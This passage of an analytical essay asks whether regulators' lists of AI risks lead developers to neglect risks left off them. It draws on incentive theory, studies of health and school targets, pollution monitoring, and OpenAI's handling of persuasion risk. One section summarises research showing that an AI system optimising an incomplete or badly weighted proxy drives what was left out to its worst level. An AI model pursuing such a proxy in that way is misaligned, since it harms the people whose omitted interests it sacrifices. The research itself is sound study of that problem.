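The example also assumes that every extra point on the listed risk keeps earning the higher reward. Many checks instead set a threshold that a developer either meets or does not. Suppose the developer needs 60 units of effort to meet the threshold and gains nothing from overseers by going further. It would then spend 60 units on the listed risk and 40 on the other, and total protection would be just under 14.1, almost the same as before. A modest threshold therefore does little harm, but one that took 90 units to meet would do as much harm as the tripled reward.

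Without the limit of 100 units, the developer can buy as much effort as it wants at a constant price. The price is set so that it again buys 50 units for each risk when the rewards are equal. When the reward for listed work triples, the developer buys 450 units of it. It still buys 50 units of unlisted work, because the cost and reward of that work haven't changed. Listed work now gets nine times as much effort as unlisted work, but it hasn't crowded out unlisted work.

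Real hiring probably lies between these cases. Suppose the cost of the next unit of work rises in proportion to the effort the developer already employs, as it might if few people had the right skills. Tripling the reward then raises listed work to about 154 units and reduces unlisted work to about 17. This is severe crowding out, yet total protection rises to 16.5 because the developer does so much more safety work.

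### When listed work also protects against other risks

So far each unit of effort has protected against only one risk. Now suppose listed work spills over, so that 10 units of it protect against the unlisted risk as much as 5 units aimed at that risk directly. If the developer keeps the same splits as before, the 50/50 split puts 50 units of direct work and 25 from spillover toward the unlisted risk, or 75 effective units. The 90/10 split puts 10 units of direct work and 45 from spillover toward it, or 55.

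The unlisted risk loses 20 effective units, compared with 40 without spillover. On a fixed budget, it always loses something unless spillover is complete, because each unit of work moved away from it gives back only part of a unit. Total protection across the two risks still rises, from 15.7 to 16.9, because some of the work now helps with both.

| Reward and budget | Listed work | Unlisted work | Total protection, no spillover | Effective units on the unlisted risk, half spillover |
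|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 75 |
| Listed reward tripled, fixed budget | 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 55 |
| Listed reward tripled, rising cost of effort | 154 | 17 | 16.5 | 94 |
| Listed reward tripled, constant price | 450 | 50 | 28.3 | 275 |

The difference between effort and protection is clearest in the case with rising costs, where the developer cuts work on the unlisted risk by two-thirds but that risk ends up better covered than before. Spillover of about a third would be enough to keep coverage at its previous level.

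Spillover differs from the mutual support in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. When tasks support each other, work on a listed risk makes work on an unlisted risk easier, so the developer has reason to do more work on the unlisted one. Spillover reduces the unlisted risk with no extra work, and managers might even conclude that this risk needs no team of its own. Spillover can also be negative, as when a developer reads more of its customers' conversations to catch would-be bomb makers and so increases the risk to privacy.

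### Optimising a goal that leaves something out

Research on AI systems that pursue incomplete goals offers a more alarming result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but the robot's goal, called the proxy, rises only with the ones the person described. If the robot stands for a developer and the proxy for the shared criteria, the model represents premises 3 and 4 without any mitigating factors.

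The result depends mainly on the assumptions that all the attributes draw on shared resources and that the robot pushes the proxy as high as those resources allow. Once the resources are fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise something on its list, so the process would not have settled.

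Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest level need not be a disaster if that level is tolerable. The paper's main theorem shows that it becomes one if, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, completely optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions about how the attributes combine.

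Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they have the system optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also had the system optimise every other pair of the four attributes, and utility eventually fell each time.

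A developer that cared only about the listed risk would put all 100 units into it. Total protection would then be 10, well below the 12.6 at 90/10. The damage depends on what happens when nobody works on the unlisted risk. The loss is small if the chatbot gets more film dates wrong, but the harm has no such obvious limit if AI can help someone take over a government.

An incomplete list can do good for a while, as the early rise in the recommendation example shows, especially if overseers chose the risks that developers had neglected most. Suppose the developer had begun with 20 units on the listed risk and 80 on the other, for a total of 13.4. Moving effort to the listed risk would raise the total until the split reached 50/50, and the total would fall below its starting value only past 80/20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar general result. If the robot wastes nothing and its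 list contains the attributes that matter most at the margin, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements. If the person also keeps updating the list, and the robot does not move too fast between updates, the gains continue until the most important attributes matter equally.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extended the result to proxies that omit nothing. They were responding to Neth's objection that the earlier model covered only proxies with missing attributes. In their version, the AI system's objective includes everything people care about but may trade one thing off against another at the wrong rate. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant, with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the system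 may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely.

Their theorem concerns the outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If people consider even one of these outcomes very bad, some proxy that includes every attribute will lead to that outcome as optimisation becomes more powerful. Adding a risk to the shared criteria may therefore not be enough if overseers give it little weight. The developer at 90/10 is in this position, since it still gains something from work on the unlisted risk, but far less than from work on the other risk.

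Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but acknowledge that they have not shown them to be likely, which would require assumptions about how training selects a system's goals. Likewise, a badly weighted list of criteria for developers could lead to a terrible outcome, but the theorem gives no probability that the lists now in use will.

### What else rewards work on unlisted risks

A company is only partly like this robot. It does not optimise completely, because once it has passed a check, it usually has other uses for its staff, most of them commercial. Its safety budget can also grow, and people other than its overseers can reward or punish it.

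Liability is one such influence, as the Character.ai settlement showed. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a similar case when they compare employees with people who own the assets they work with. In the fast-food chains they describe, managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit, while franchisees gave up at most 10% of their sales in royalties. Franchisees could be rewarded this strongly for sales because they also had a stake in the restaurant's long-term value and would lose money if they neglected it. A developer that has to pay for unlisted harms is more like a franchisee, so overseers can reward its listed work more strongly with less fear that it will neglect unlisted risks.

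Reputation can have the same effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The agencies therefore spend money on safety, and the developer has a reason to as well because it can charge more for a safer model. But the developer does not receive the full value of the improvement, so it may invest less than is best for the whole market.

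These market rewards encourage work on some unlisted risks much more than others. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. Bad advice has an identifiable victim, who can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Someone who loses political rights because AI helped a small group take power may never have been a customer and may no longer have a court to turn to. Liability and reputation therefore protect least against AI-assisted seizures of power, the omitted risk that best supports premise 2.

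Some staff may keep working on a risk the criteria leave out because they care about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who enjoy their work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it. A researcher who joined a developer because they worried about concentrated power, for example, might keep studying it without credit from overseers. The size of this effect depends on how freely staff can choose their projects, and managers who face a deadline on a listed risk can reassign them.

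### Weak standards and single safety scores

Safety rules can also backfire for reasons unrelated to the risks they leave out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use. Each pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement. They share revenue that grows with the safety of the final product.

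In one of their examples, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. Suppose the two companies split the revenue evenly. The first brings safety to 0.25 and the second raises it to 0.5. The first receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires only the second company to reach 0.49. The first can then do no safety work, knowing that the second must make up the difference, and keep all of its 0.245 in revenue, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

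That drop is tiny, but it could be larger. With the same costs and an even split of revenue, requiring a level of 0.38 from the second company would be enough to make the first stop investing, and safety would then fall to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the second company alone has this effect however the two divide the revenue, so long as neither takes everything. Standards for both companies can instead raise safety. When the first must reach 0.5 and the second must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies can earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

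The backfiring may depend on how Laufer and colleagues set up their model. Tsoy reports instead that a minimum safety level for either the developer or the firms it supplies leads to more investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and says they left out direct competition between the firms that adapt the AI model, which also contributes to it. In Tsoy's model, safety costs rise in proportion to the amount of training data, and there is no fixed budget.

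Both models represent safety as a single quantity, which makes them unsuitable for testing premise 4. Laufer and colleagues combine all harms, from physical injury to damage to political institutions, into "a single scalar", or one number. Representing crowding out takes at least two numbers, because effort on one risk has to fall when work on another is rewarded more. If a developer moves 40 units of effort from one risk to another, a single score shows only the net change and not who has lost protection. A minimum for that score would also be a minimum for safety as a whole, which no overseer can measure. The backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' model shifts work from one company to another, whereas the claim about shared criteria concerns a shift from one risk to another within a company.

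Laufer and colleagues also have a version of their model with two attributes, safety and performance, whose costs can interact. When the standard binds the first company and it invests in both, each extra unit of required safety lowers its investment in performance by an amount that corresponds to the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ in the multitask model. Relabelling performance as protection against an unlisted risk would give a simple model of crowding out, but it would require assuming that customers pay for that protection in the same way they pay for performance. This is least likely for harms that fall on other people.

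### Fixed budgets and carry-over

Whether shared criteria crowd out work on other risks therefore depends on how far developers' safety budgets can grow. Whether people end up less safe also depends on how much the work on one risk helps reduce others. None of the studies behind these models measured either factor at an AI company. Governments have rewarded some tasks and not others in hospitals and schools for decades, so crowding out can be tested more directly there.

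A developer with growing revenue can pay for more safety staff, but it may need months to find people who can evaluate a model for signs of deception. The time between the end of training and a planned release is also limited, and every test that overseers require uses some of it. Crowding out is therefore most likely soon after overseers add a requirement and may fade as the developer hires, so Premise 4 could be true over six months but false over five years.

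How much work on one risk helps with another depends on the two risks. Security measures that stop outsiders from stealing a model might also make it harder for an insider to secretly alter the model's instructions, which would help against a seizure of power. But testing whether a model can help someone culture a virus reveals almost nothing about how it affects a lonely teenager who talks to it for six hours a day. Shared criteria are most likely to lead developers to neglect an unlisted risk when addressing it takes the same scarce staff and computing time as the listed risks, and work on the listed risks does little to reduce it.

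## What happened to unmeasured work in hospitals, schools and pollution control

A government that rewards only part of a job assumes that the measured part can represent the whole, an assumption Bevan and Hood identified behind England's health targets. Researchers can test this assumption only if someone has also recorded the unrewarded part. British family practices have such records because they log patients' tests and prescriptions electronically, whether or not anyone pays extra for that work.

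### Family doctors and the tasks nobody paid for

In 2004 the UK began basing up to a quarter of family doctors' income on a list of targets called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. A practice earned more points when it did certain things for a larger share of its patients, such as recording the blood pressure of those with diabetes. In 2007 a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor. The list had 76 clinical targets and 70 others, partly to keep doctors from focusing on too narrow a range of work.

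*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) tested whether doctors neglected other work anyway. It used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices and covered 42 activities, 23 that the scheme paid for and 19 that it did not. For each activity, it extended the trend from the three years to March 2003, before the targets were public, and compared this projection with what the practices did in the first and third years of the scheme.

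| Gap between actual and projected rates, in percentage points | First year (2004–05) | Third year (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurements, such as checking cholesterol in heart patients | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unpaid measurements, such as checking blood glucose in patients with high blood pressure | +0.3 (not significant) | −5.6 |
| Paid prescribing and vaccination | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid prescribing and vaccination | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.7 |

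In the first year, practices did much more paid work than the trend predicted and about the predicted amount of unpaid work. By the third year, they were doing less unpaid work than the trend predicted, most clearly on measurements. Premise 4 requires this comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the list.

The average rate for unpaid measurements still rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years, but more slowly than before. For example, practices had a blood glucose reading for 46.0% of patients with high blood pressure in 2002–03 and for 78.4% in 2006–07, below the 91.4% projected for that year.

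The result depends heavily on such projections because the scheme began nationwide all at once, leaving no practices outside it for comparison. The rapid growth in blood glucose testing might have slowed anyway once practices had tested the patients who were easiest to reach. Doran and colleagues used a transformation that reduces the distortion near 100%, but a practice may reach its practical limit well below 100%. They also predicted the third year of data from the first two, with only small errors. That is reassuring about predictions one year ahead, but the main result depends on a prediction four years ahead.

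By the third year, five of the 17 paid measurements were also below their projected trends, by between 1.3 and 2.5 points. Neglect is unlikely to explain these shortfalls, because doctors were paid for that work. The shortfalls for unpaid measurements were mostly larger, up to 9.9 points. Crowding out therefore probably explains part of the 5.6-point gap, but overly optimistic projections may explain some of it.

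Another possible explanation is that doctors had always considered the paid activities more important. Doran (2011) replied that the four activities with the highest rates before the scheme were ones it left out. He also argued that if payment had made no difference, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that doctors changed their priorities just as the payments began. The timing argument is stronger, because the study's data show that all four activities consist of avoiding an unsuitable drug, such as a decongestant for an ear infection, and a high rate of not prescribing a drug shows little about how much effort doctors put into avoiding it.

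Scotland stopped the payments in 2016 while England kept them, which allowed a comparison. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* reports that, compared with England, the documented quality of care in Scotland fell within a year on 12 of the 16 indicators studied. After three years, it was more than 20 percentage points lower for two complex processes. Some of this may reflect worse record-keeping rather than worse care. The result supports premise 3, that effort follows the list, but it does not test premise 4 because the work studied had been on the list.

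Even if the scheme crowded out work it didn't pay for, patients may have gained overall if the paid work did more for their health. But the payments may not have favoured the work that helped patients most. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the money attached to clinical indicators with published estimates of the lives and healthy years that each could save, and found no relationship. An overseer that gives most credit for work on the risks that are easiest to test could make the same mistake.

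### American clinics with and without bonuses

Researchers could compare medical groups in California that received bonuses with similar groups elsewhere that did not. PacifiCare, a large health insurer, announced in 2002 that it would pay bonuses to groups that met targets on five clinical measures, such as the share of women screened for cervical cancer. The bonuses were modest, at most about $30,000 a year for an average-sized group. In 2003 PacifiCare joined five other insurers in a larger scheme that paid for most of the same measures, and the potential bonus for the average group rose roughly tenfold.

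Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, compared the Californian groups with groups in Washington and Oregon that also worked with PacifiCare. PacifiCare published quality scores in both regions but paid bonuses only in California. Cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to the comparison groups in the first year of the larger scheme and by 6.0 in the second. Breast cancer screening, which also earned bonuses, showed no clear effect.

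The insurers did not reward screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, until 2004. Relative to the north-west, Californian screening rates were 2.5 points lower under PacifiCare's own scheme and 5.3 points lower in the first year of the larger one. Once the insurers rewarded screening, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The average Californian rate fell from 16.2% in 2001 to 14.9% in 2002, while the north-western rate rose from 11.6% to 15.3%. In 2003 both rose, but California's rose more slowly, to 20.2% against 22.8% in the north-west.

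The recovery after 2004 is what one would expect if the list itself had held chlamydia screening back. The earlier timing fits less well. Under the multitask model, unrewarded work falls because rewarded work takes up more effort. But the screening rate was already behind while only PacifiCare was paying, and none of the three measures for which groups could realistically earn its bonuses had risen detectably by then. The groups may have been preparing for the larger scheme, which they already knew was coming, or something unrelated may have happened in one of the regions. The comparison included only 20 north-western groups with chlamydia data, against 127 in California.

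Mullen and colleagues had expected chlamydia screening to benefit from the bonuses because, like cervical cancer screening, it depends on identifying the right patients and getting them to make an appointment. A clinic with automated reminders could use them for both. The researchers found no such benefit. They tentatively suggest that adding another test to a reminder system still costs something, and that clinics had no financial reason to accept even a small cost for a test that earned them nothing.

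Performance on a measure could fall even when a scheme paid for it. PacifiCare paid for the use of preferred antibiotics, but the larger scheme did not, so this measure was worth only about a tenth as much to a clinic as those that both schemes paid for. Relative to the north-west, the use of preferred antibiotics fell by 2.8 points in the first year of the larger scheme and 3.4 in the second, though the first estimate is only weakly significant. This resembles the badly weighted objective that Cross and colleagues described, which includes everything but gives some things too little weight.

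Other measures that earned no bonus, including the management of cholesterol-lowering drugs, showed no clear change. With 14 measures and several periods, a few differences will look significant by chance. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the bonuses neither greatly improved quality nor notably disrupted care, but they warn against dismissing the danger, because much of what matters in health care is not observed.

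English hospitals provide a clearer case of no harm. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times for treatment and put managers under heavy pressure to meet them. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not have the same regime. It found that the targets shortened waits, and it found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health. The comparison could still miss neglect in work that hospital statistics do not record, and the two countries differed in other ways.

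### Subjects that did not count

Chicago began to attach serious consequences to test scores in 1996–97. Pupils in three grades had to meet minimum standards in reading and mathematics or attend summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. In the first year, 71 elementary schools went on probation.

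Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, followed individual pupils and compared their scores with the district's earlier trend and with changes in other large midwestern cities. Scores rose sharply in reading and mathematics, which carried consequences, and significantly more slowly in science and social studies, which did not. Jacob concludes that teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies.

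That conclusion is plausible, but the difference in growth rates is not enough to establish it. Science scores would have risen more slowly than mathematics scores even if teachers had kept the same amount of time for science and added mathematics lessons. The difference compares unlisted work with listed work, but premise 4 calls for comparing unlisted work with what it would have been without the list. A Kentucky survey that Jacob cites is better evidence that teachers take time from one subject to give to another. The state tested different subjects in different grades, and teachers moved time between mathematics and science to match the subject tested in their grade.

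Chicago's teachers also seem to have narrowed their teaching within mathematics. Pupils improved most in computation and number concepts, which the city's test emphasised, and little if at all in estimation, interpreting data and solving problems with several steps. Scores on a separate, lower-stakes state exam showed no comparable jump. Teachers can therefore neglect parts of a tested subject just as they can neglect untested subjects.

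An experiment in India had the opposite result for unrewarded school subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly chose which government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh would offer teachers bonuses for improving pupils' mathematics and language scores. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. Because the schools were chosen at random, this comparison is more reliable than one based on a trend estimated from a few earlier years.

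Two things may explain the difference from Chicago. Teachers in the bonus schools reported teaching more, including extra classes outside normal hours, so they were not just dividing a fixed school day differently. Better reading also helps a child understand a science textbook without extra work from the teacher. However, the experiment lasted only two years, and its results may not apply to workplaces where everyone is already busy, because these teachers had room to do more.

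### Cleaner air on the days that counted

In the cases so far, the unrewarded work was a different kind of task from the rewarded work. American air-pollution rules instead left some days unmeasured. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure fine particles in the air only once every six days, and it published the schedule in advance. Counties that broke the pollution limits faced stricter controls on factories and could lose federal money for roads.

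Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite observations to track pollution between measurements. From 2001 to 2013, particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's readings were above the annual limit, and disappeared when they were far below it.

The monitoring schedule very probably caused the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution did not follow the six-day cycle near sites that measured it every day, or near more than 800 monitors that mostly kept the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap also closed at sites where the EPA retired the monitor. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which urges people to drive less and save energy,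 on a day when monitoring was due.

This is gaming under the rule that made Volkswagen's emissions on the road a listed risk, because the limits are meant to protect people every day of the year. But Zou also tested whether polluters had moved emissions from monitored days to unmonitored ones, which would be a form of crowding out. He compared sites that lost their monitors with sites in the same state that kept them. After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently cut back on monitored days without polluting more on other days.

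The cyclical gap is much better established than this last result. The satellite measures the whole column of air only once each morning, and Zou's estimate of the change in pollution across all days is not statistically significant, so he could have missed a small shift of emissions to unmonitored days. His main finding still shows that premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false. People targeted their effort at the days the overseer checked, and as far as anyone can tell, the unchecked days were no worse than they would have been without the checks.

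### What separates the cases

| Case | What was at stake | What happened to unrewarded work | Period observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK family doctors (Doran and colleagues) | Up to 25% of income | No effect at first, then slower improvement than projected | 3 years |
| Californian clinics (Mullen and colleagues) | Bonuses, about ten times larger after the first phase | One measure lagged until it joined the list; others mixed or unchanged | About 2 years |
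| English hospitals (Propper and colleagues) | Pressure on managers | No diversion found | Early 2000s |
| Chicago schools (Jacob) | Jobs, and pupils' promotion to the next grade | Slower growth than in tested subjects | Up to 4 years |
| Indian schools (Muralidharan and Sundararaman) | Bonuses for teachers | Improved | 2 years |
| US air monitoring (Zou) | Federal penalties for the county | Little or no change | 13 years |

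The strength of the reward does not reliably predict whether unmeasured work suffered in these cases. Stronger rewards did increase the rewarded work more. In California, the small bonuses had no measurable benefit, while the larger ones raised cervical cancer screening. But Propper and colleagues found no harm to other care in English hospitals, even though managers there were under intense pressure. A strong reward seems to make crowding out possible but not inevitable.

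Limited time explains more of these results. A Kentucky teacher who adds an hour of mathematics to the school day has to take it from another subject, and a family doctor has only a few minutes with each patient. The Indian teachers could add hours, and a factory that cuts production on a monitored day does not have to produce more on the next. This pattern fits the models with fixed and expandable budgets. However, none of these studies measured how much spare capacity people had, so the explanation is an inference from their results.

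The evidence on shared skills is less encouraging than the idea of spillover suggests, because spillover appears more dependable when it happens by itself than when somebody has to decide to extend a tool to work that earns no credit. Clinics had, or could have built, reminder systems that would have worked as well for chlamydia as for cervical cancer, but nobody seems to have extended them to chlamydia testing, which was unpaid. In India, the benefit reached other subjects because pupils who read better could use that skill in every lesson.

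British family doctors may be a partial exception. Doran and colleagues report that earlier research on small groups of patients found some benefit in the scheme's first year for unpaid tasks that concerned a paid condition, such as an extra check for someone with diabetes, but none for conditions outside the scheme. A doctor who is already seeing a patient about diabetes can do one more test with little extra work. If this is right, developers should neglect unlisted risks less when they arise in the same place as a listed one than when they involve a different product, team or group of users.

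Time is the most awkward condition, because the evidence runs against the expectation that crowding out fades as an organisation hires. Among family doctors, work the scheme did not pay for showed no effect in the first year and fell behind only later. By then most practices had passed the level at which the scheme stopped paying for further improvement, so they might have been expected to have time for other work.

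The delay has several possible explanations. Doctors may have handled the paid work at first through extra effort that they could not keep up. The scheme also introduced computer prompts during consultations, which may have trained doctors over the years to focus on the prompted tasks. Or the delay may be partly an illusion, since projections become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. Few other studies can settle the matter. Many of the studies in *From Volume to Value*, a systematic review of payment schemes for preventive care, followed their subjects for only about six to 24 months, which might be too short to detect a delayed effect.

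All the measured harms were modest. In the worst-affected group of tasks that Doran and colleagues studied, unpaid work ended less than six points below its projected level on average, and it was still improving. Nobody behaved like the contractor who gives up all care to finish on time, or the robot that drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Doctors and teachers never worked only for the reward. They also have professional standards, patients and parents who complain, and colleagues who notice poor work.

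These studies may also understate the problem, because they could observe only unrewarded work that somebody recorded. Doran and colleagues chose activities with clear guidelines and reliable data, and Jacob needed science scores to show that the subject had lagged. Nobody has comparable figures for whether a doctor listened carefully or a teacher encouraged a curious child. If people most neglect the work that is hardest to observe, the losses were larger than these studies measured.

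### Which of these conditions hold for AI safety teams

Testers at frontier developers probably have a fixed amount of time in the weeks before a release, much like a teacher with a fixed school day. After a year or two of hiring, a developer may be more like the Indian teachers who found extra hours, unless it is still limited by people with scarce skills or by the managers who decide what they work on.

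Work on measured risks automatically reduces some unmeasured ones. Securing the computers that store a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, protects against theft whatever the thief plans to do. Much other safety work is more like the clinics' reminder system. A developer with a filter for requests about biological weapons has the staff and software to build one for signs of unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, but someone still has to define the signs, collect examples and test the result. The Californian evidence suggests that developers may not do this where it brings them no credit, even when it takes little extra work.

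Little is known about how strongly the reward influences developers. A medical practice could calculate to the pound what another point would bring. A developer that does better on a listed risk may gain an easier release, some goodwill from officials or nothing, and its staff may care about the risk far more than about any of these. Doctors also had a long tradition of doing work that the scheme ignored. Some safety researchers are similarly committed, but their profession is young and has few settled standards for what a competent team must do about risks such as concentration of power.

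Early evidence from AI is hard to interpret because California's law and the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect only in 2026. Family doctors showed no overall decline in unpaid work a year after their payments began. If the delay was real, finding that developers had not reduced work on unlisted risks by the end of 2026 would be weak evidence that they never will.

Researchers would also need a baseline. Doran and colleagues could see what practices did before anyone announced a target, because patients' records already included the tests that earned practices no money. The equivalent for AI would be a record of the staff and computing time each developer gave to each risk, kept in the same way before and after a risk joined the list. Even a short series of this kind can be useful, as with the chlamydia results, which cover the same clinics before and after the test began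 to earn them money.

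## How AI developers have treated listed and unlisted risks

The safety frameworks that frontier developers publish state which risks a company tests for, but not how many people run the tests or how much computing time the tests use. Most of the evidence on premises 3 and 4 therefore comes from what developers write about risks and what they do after something goes wrong. Persuasion is the most useful case because OpenAI put it on its own list of risks, took it off, and later put it on a list written for regulators.

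### Persuasion at OpenAI

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in beta. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. Each category had a scale from "low" to "critical". Persuasion meant the danger that a model could convince people to change their beliefs.

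The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, dropped it. Under this version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's severity floor.
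- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but the only criterion it cited was severity. It added that many of the problems require society-wide solutions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, as a result, OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before releasing them.

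The severity argument is at least consistent. An influence operation that tips a close election does serious harm, but that harm would not appear in a count of deaths or dollars. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends the narrow scope of frameworks on similar grounds, arguing that the chosen risks could be severe and widespread, have a credible path to extreme harm, and might happen suddenly or be irreversible.

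OpenAI may also have stopped tracking persuasion because it is hard to test. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it stopped tracking nuclear and radiological threats, saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But it moved those threats to a new set of "research categories", for which it promised to develop better tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even made a research category. The research categories would have been the obvious place for persuasion if the difficulty of testing it had been the main problem, so OpenAI probably also thought it less severe, or mainly someone else's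 job.

Competition may also have played a part. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn he wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Mowshowitz noted that other developers' frameworks had no such category, so OpenAI had been testing for something its rivals did not. Dropping the tests removed that burden and brought OpenAI into line with what specialists at several other companies had apparently decided. The public record does not show which of these motivated OpenAI, or whether both did.

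None of this is good evidence that overseers' criteria crowded out work on other risks. In April 2025 California had not passed its law, and the EU was still drafting its Code. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were complaining about the latest draft, which had made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. OpenAI may have taken note of the draft, but did not mention it in its explanation. OpenAI also said it was still studying how persuasive its models were and investigating influence operations, so its total effort on persuasion may not have fallen, even though it did less testing before release.

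### A category without tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's law and the EU Code. The framework covers the four risks that the Code names. California's law leaves out harmful manipulation, so OpenAI almost certainly took that category from the EU.

OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, with a description and examples for each. It gives harmful manipulation only a short paragraph, where it calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but is at an early stage with manipulation.

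The EU Code also calls for tiers for manipulation. OpenAI has published only a summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, so the full version may contain more. But OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, which suggests that it doesn't have a developed set of tiers.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring, because an influence operation is a pattern of behaviour across many accounts. Testing a single model before release will not reveal who later uses it to run a thousand accounts posing as voters. But this does not explain why OpenAI has no tiers for persuasion. It had a graded scale for persuasion in 2023, and in its 2026 document it included tiers for loss of control while admitting that most of them are exploratory.

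The most likely explanation is that OpenAI drew on work it had already done. The upper two tiers for cyber offence and CBRN repeat the thresholds in the 2025 Preparedness Framework almost word for word. Loss of control overlaps with self-improvement, which OpenAI was tracking, and with several of its research categories. OpenAI had no current thresholds for manipulation that it could reuse. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to particular legal duties.

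The case therefore supports a weak form of premise 3. An official list changed what OpenAI wrote about manipulation, but there is little sign yet that it changed how much work OpenAI did on it. The amount of work may still change, since EU enforcement had not begun when OpenAI published the document. The case is evidence against premise 4, because OpenAI had dropped the risk on its own initiative and regulators put it back.

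### Orphan risks

Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, uses this history to explain why companies neglect some risks. He defines an orphan risk as one that matters but that a company's safety apparatus is not organised to address. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He used an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to write an earlier version of the paper, which he then rewrote himself.

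Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to remain in companies' own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Persuasion is an example of a risk these filters might affect.

- Measurability: a developer can count how many steps of a laboratory procedure a model gets right. It is much harder to measure how far a model could shift opinion across a country.
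- Severity: a floor of thousands of deaths excludes most harms to politics, however large.
- Auditability: an outsider can check a refusal rate or a test score more easily than a promise to investigate misuse.
- Competitive cost: a company that delays a persuasive model loses customers to rivals that do not.

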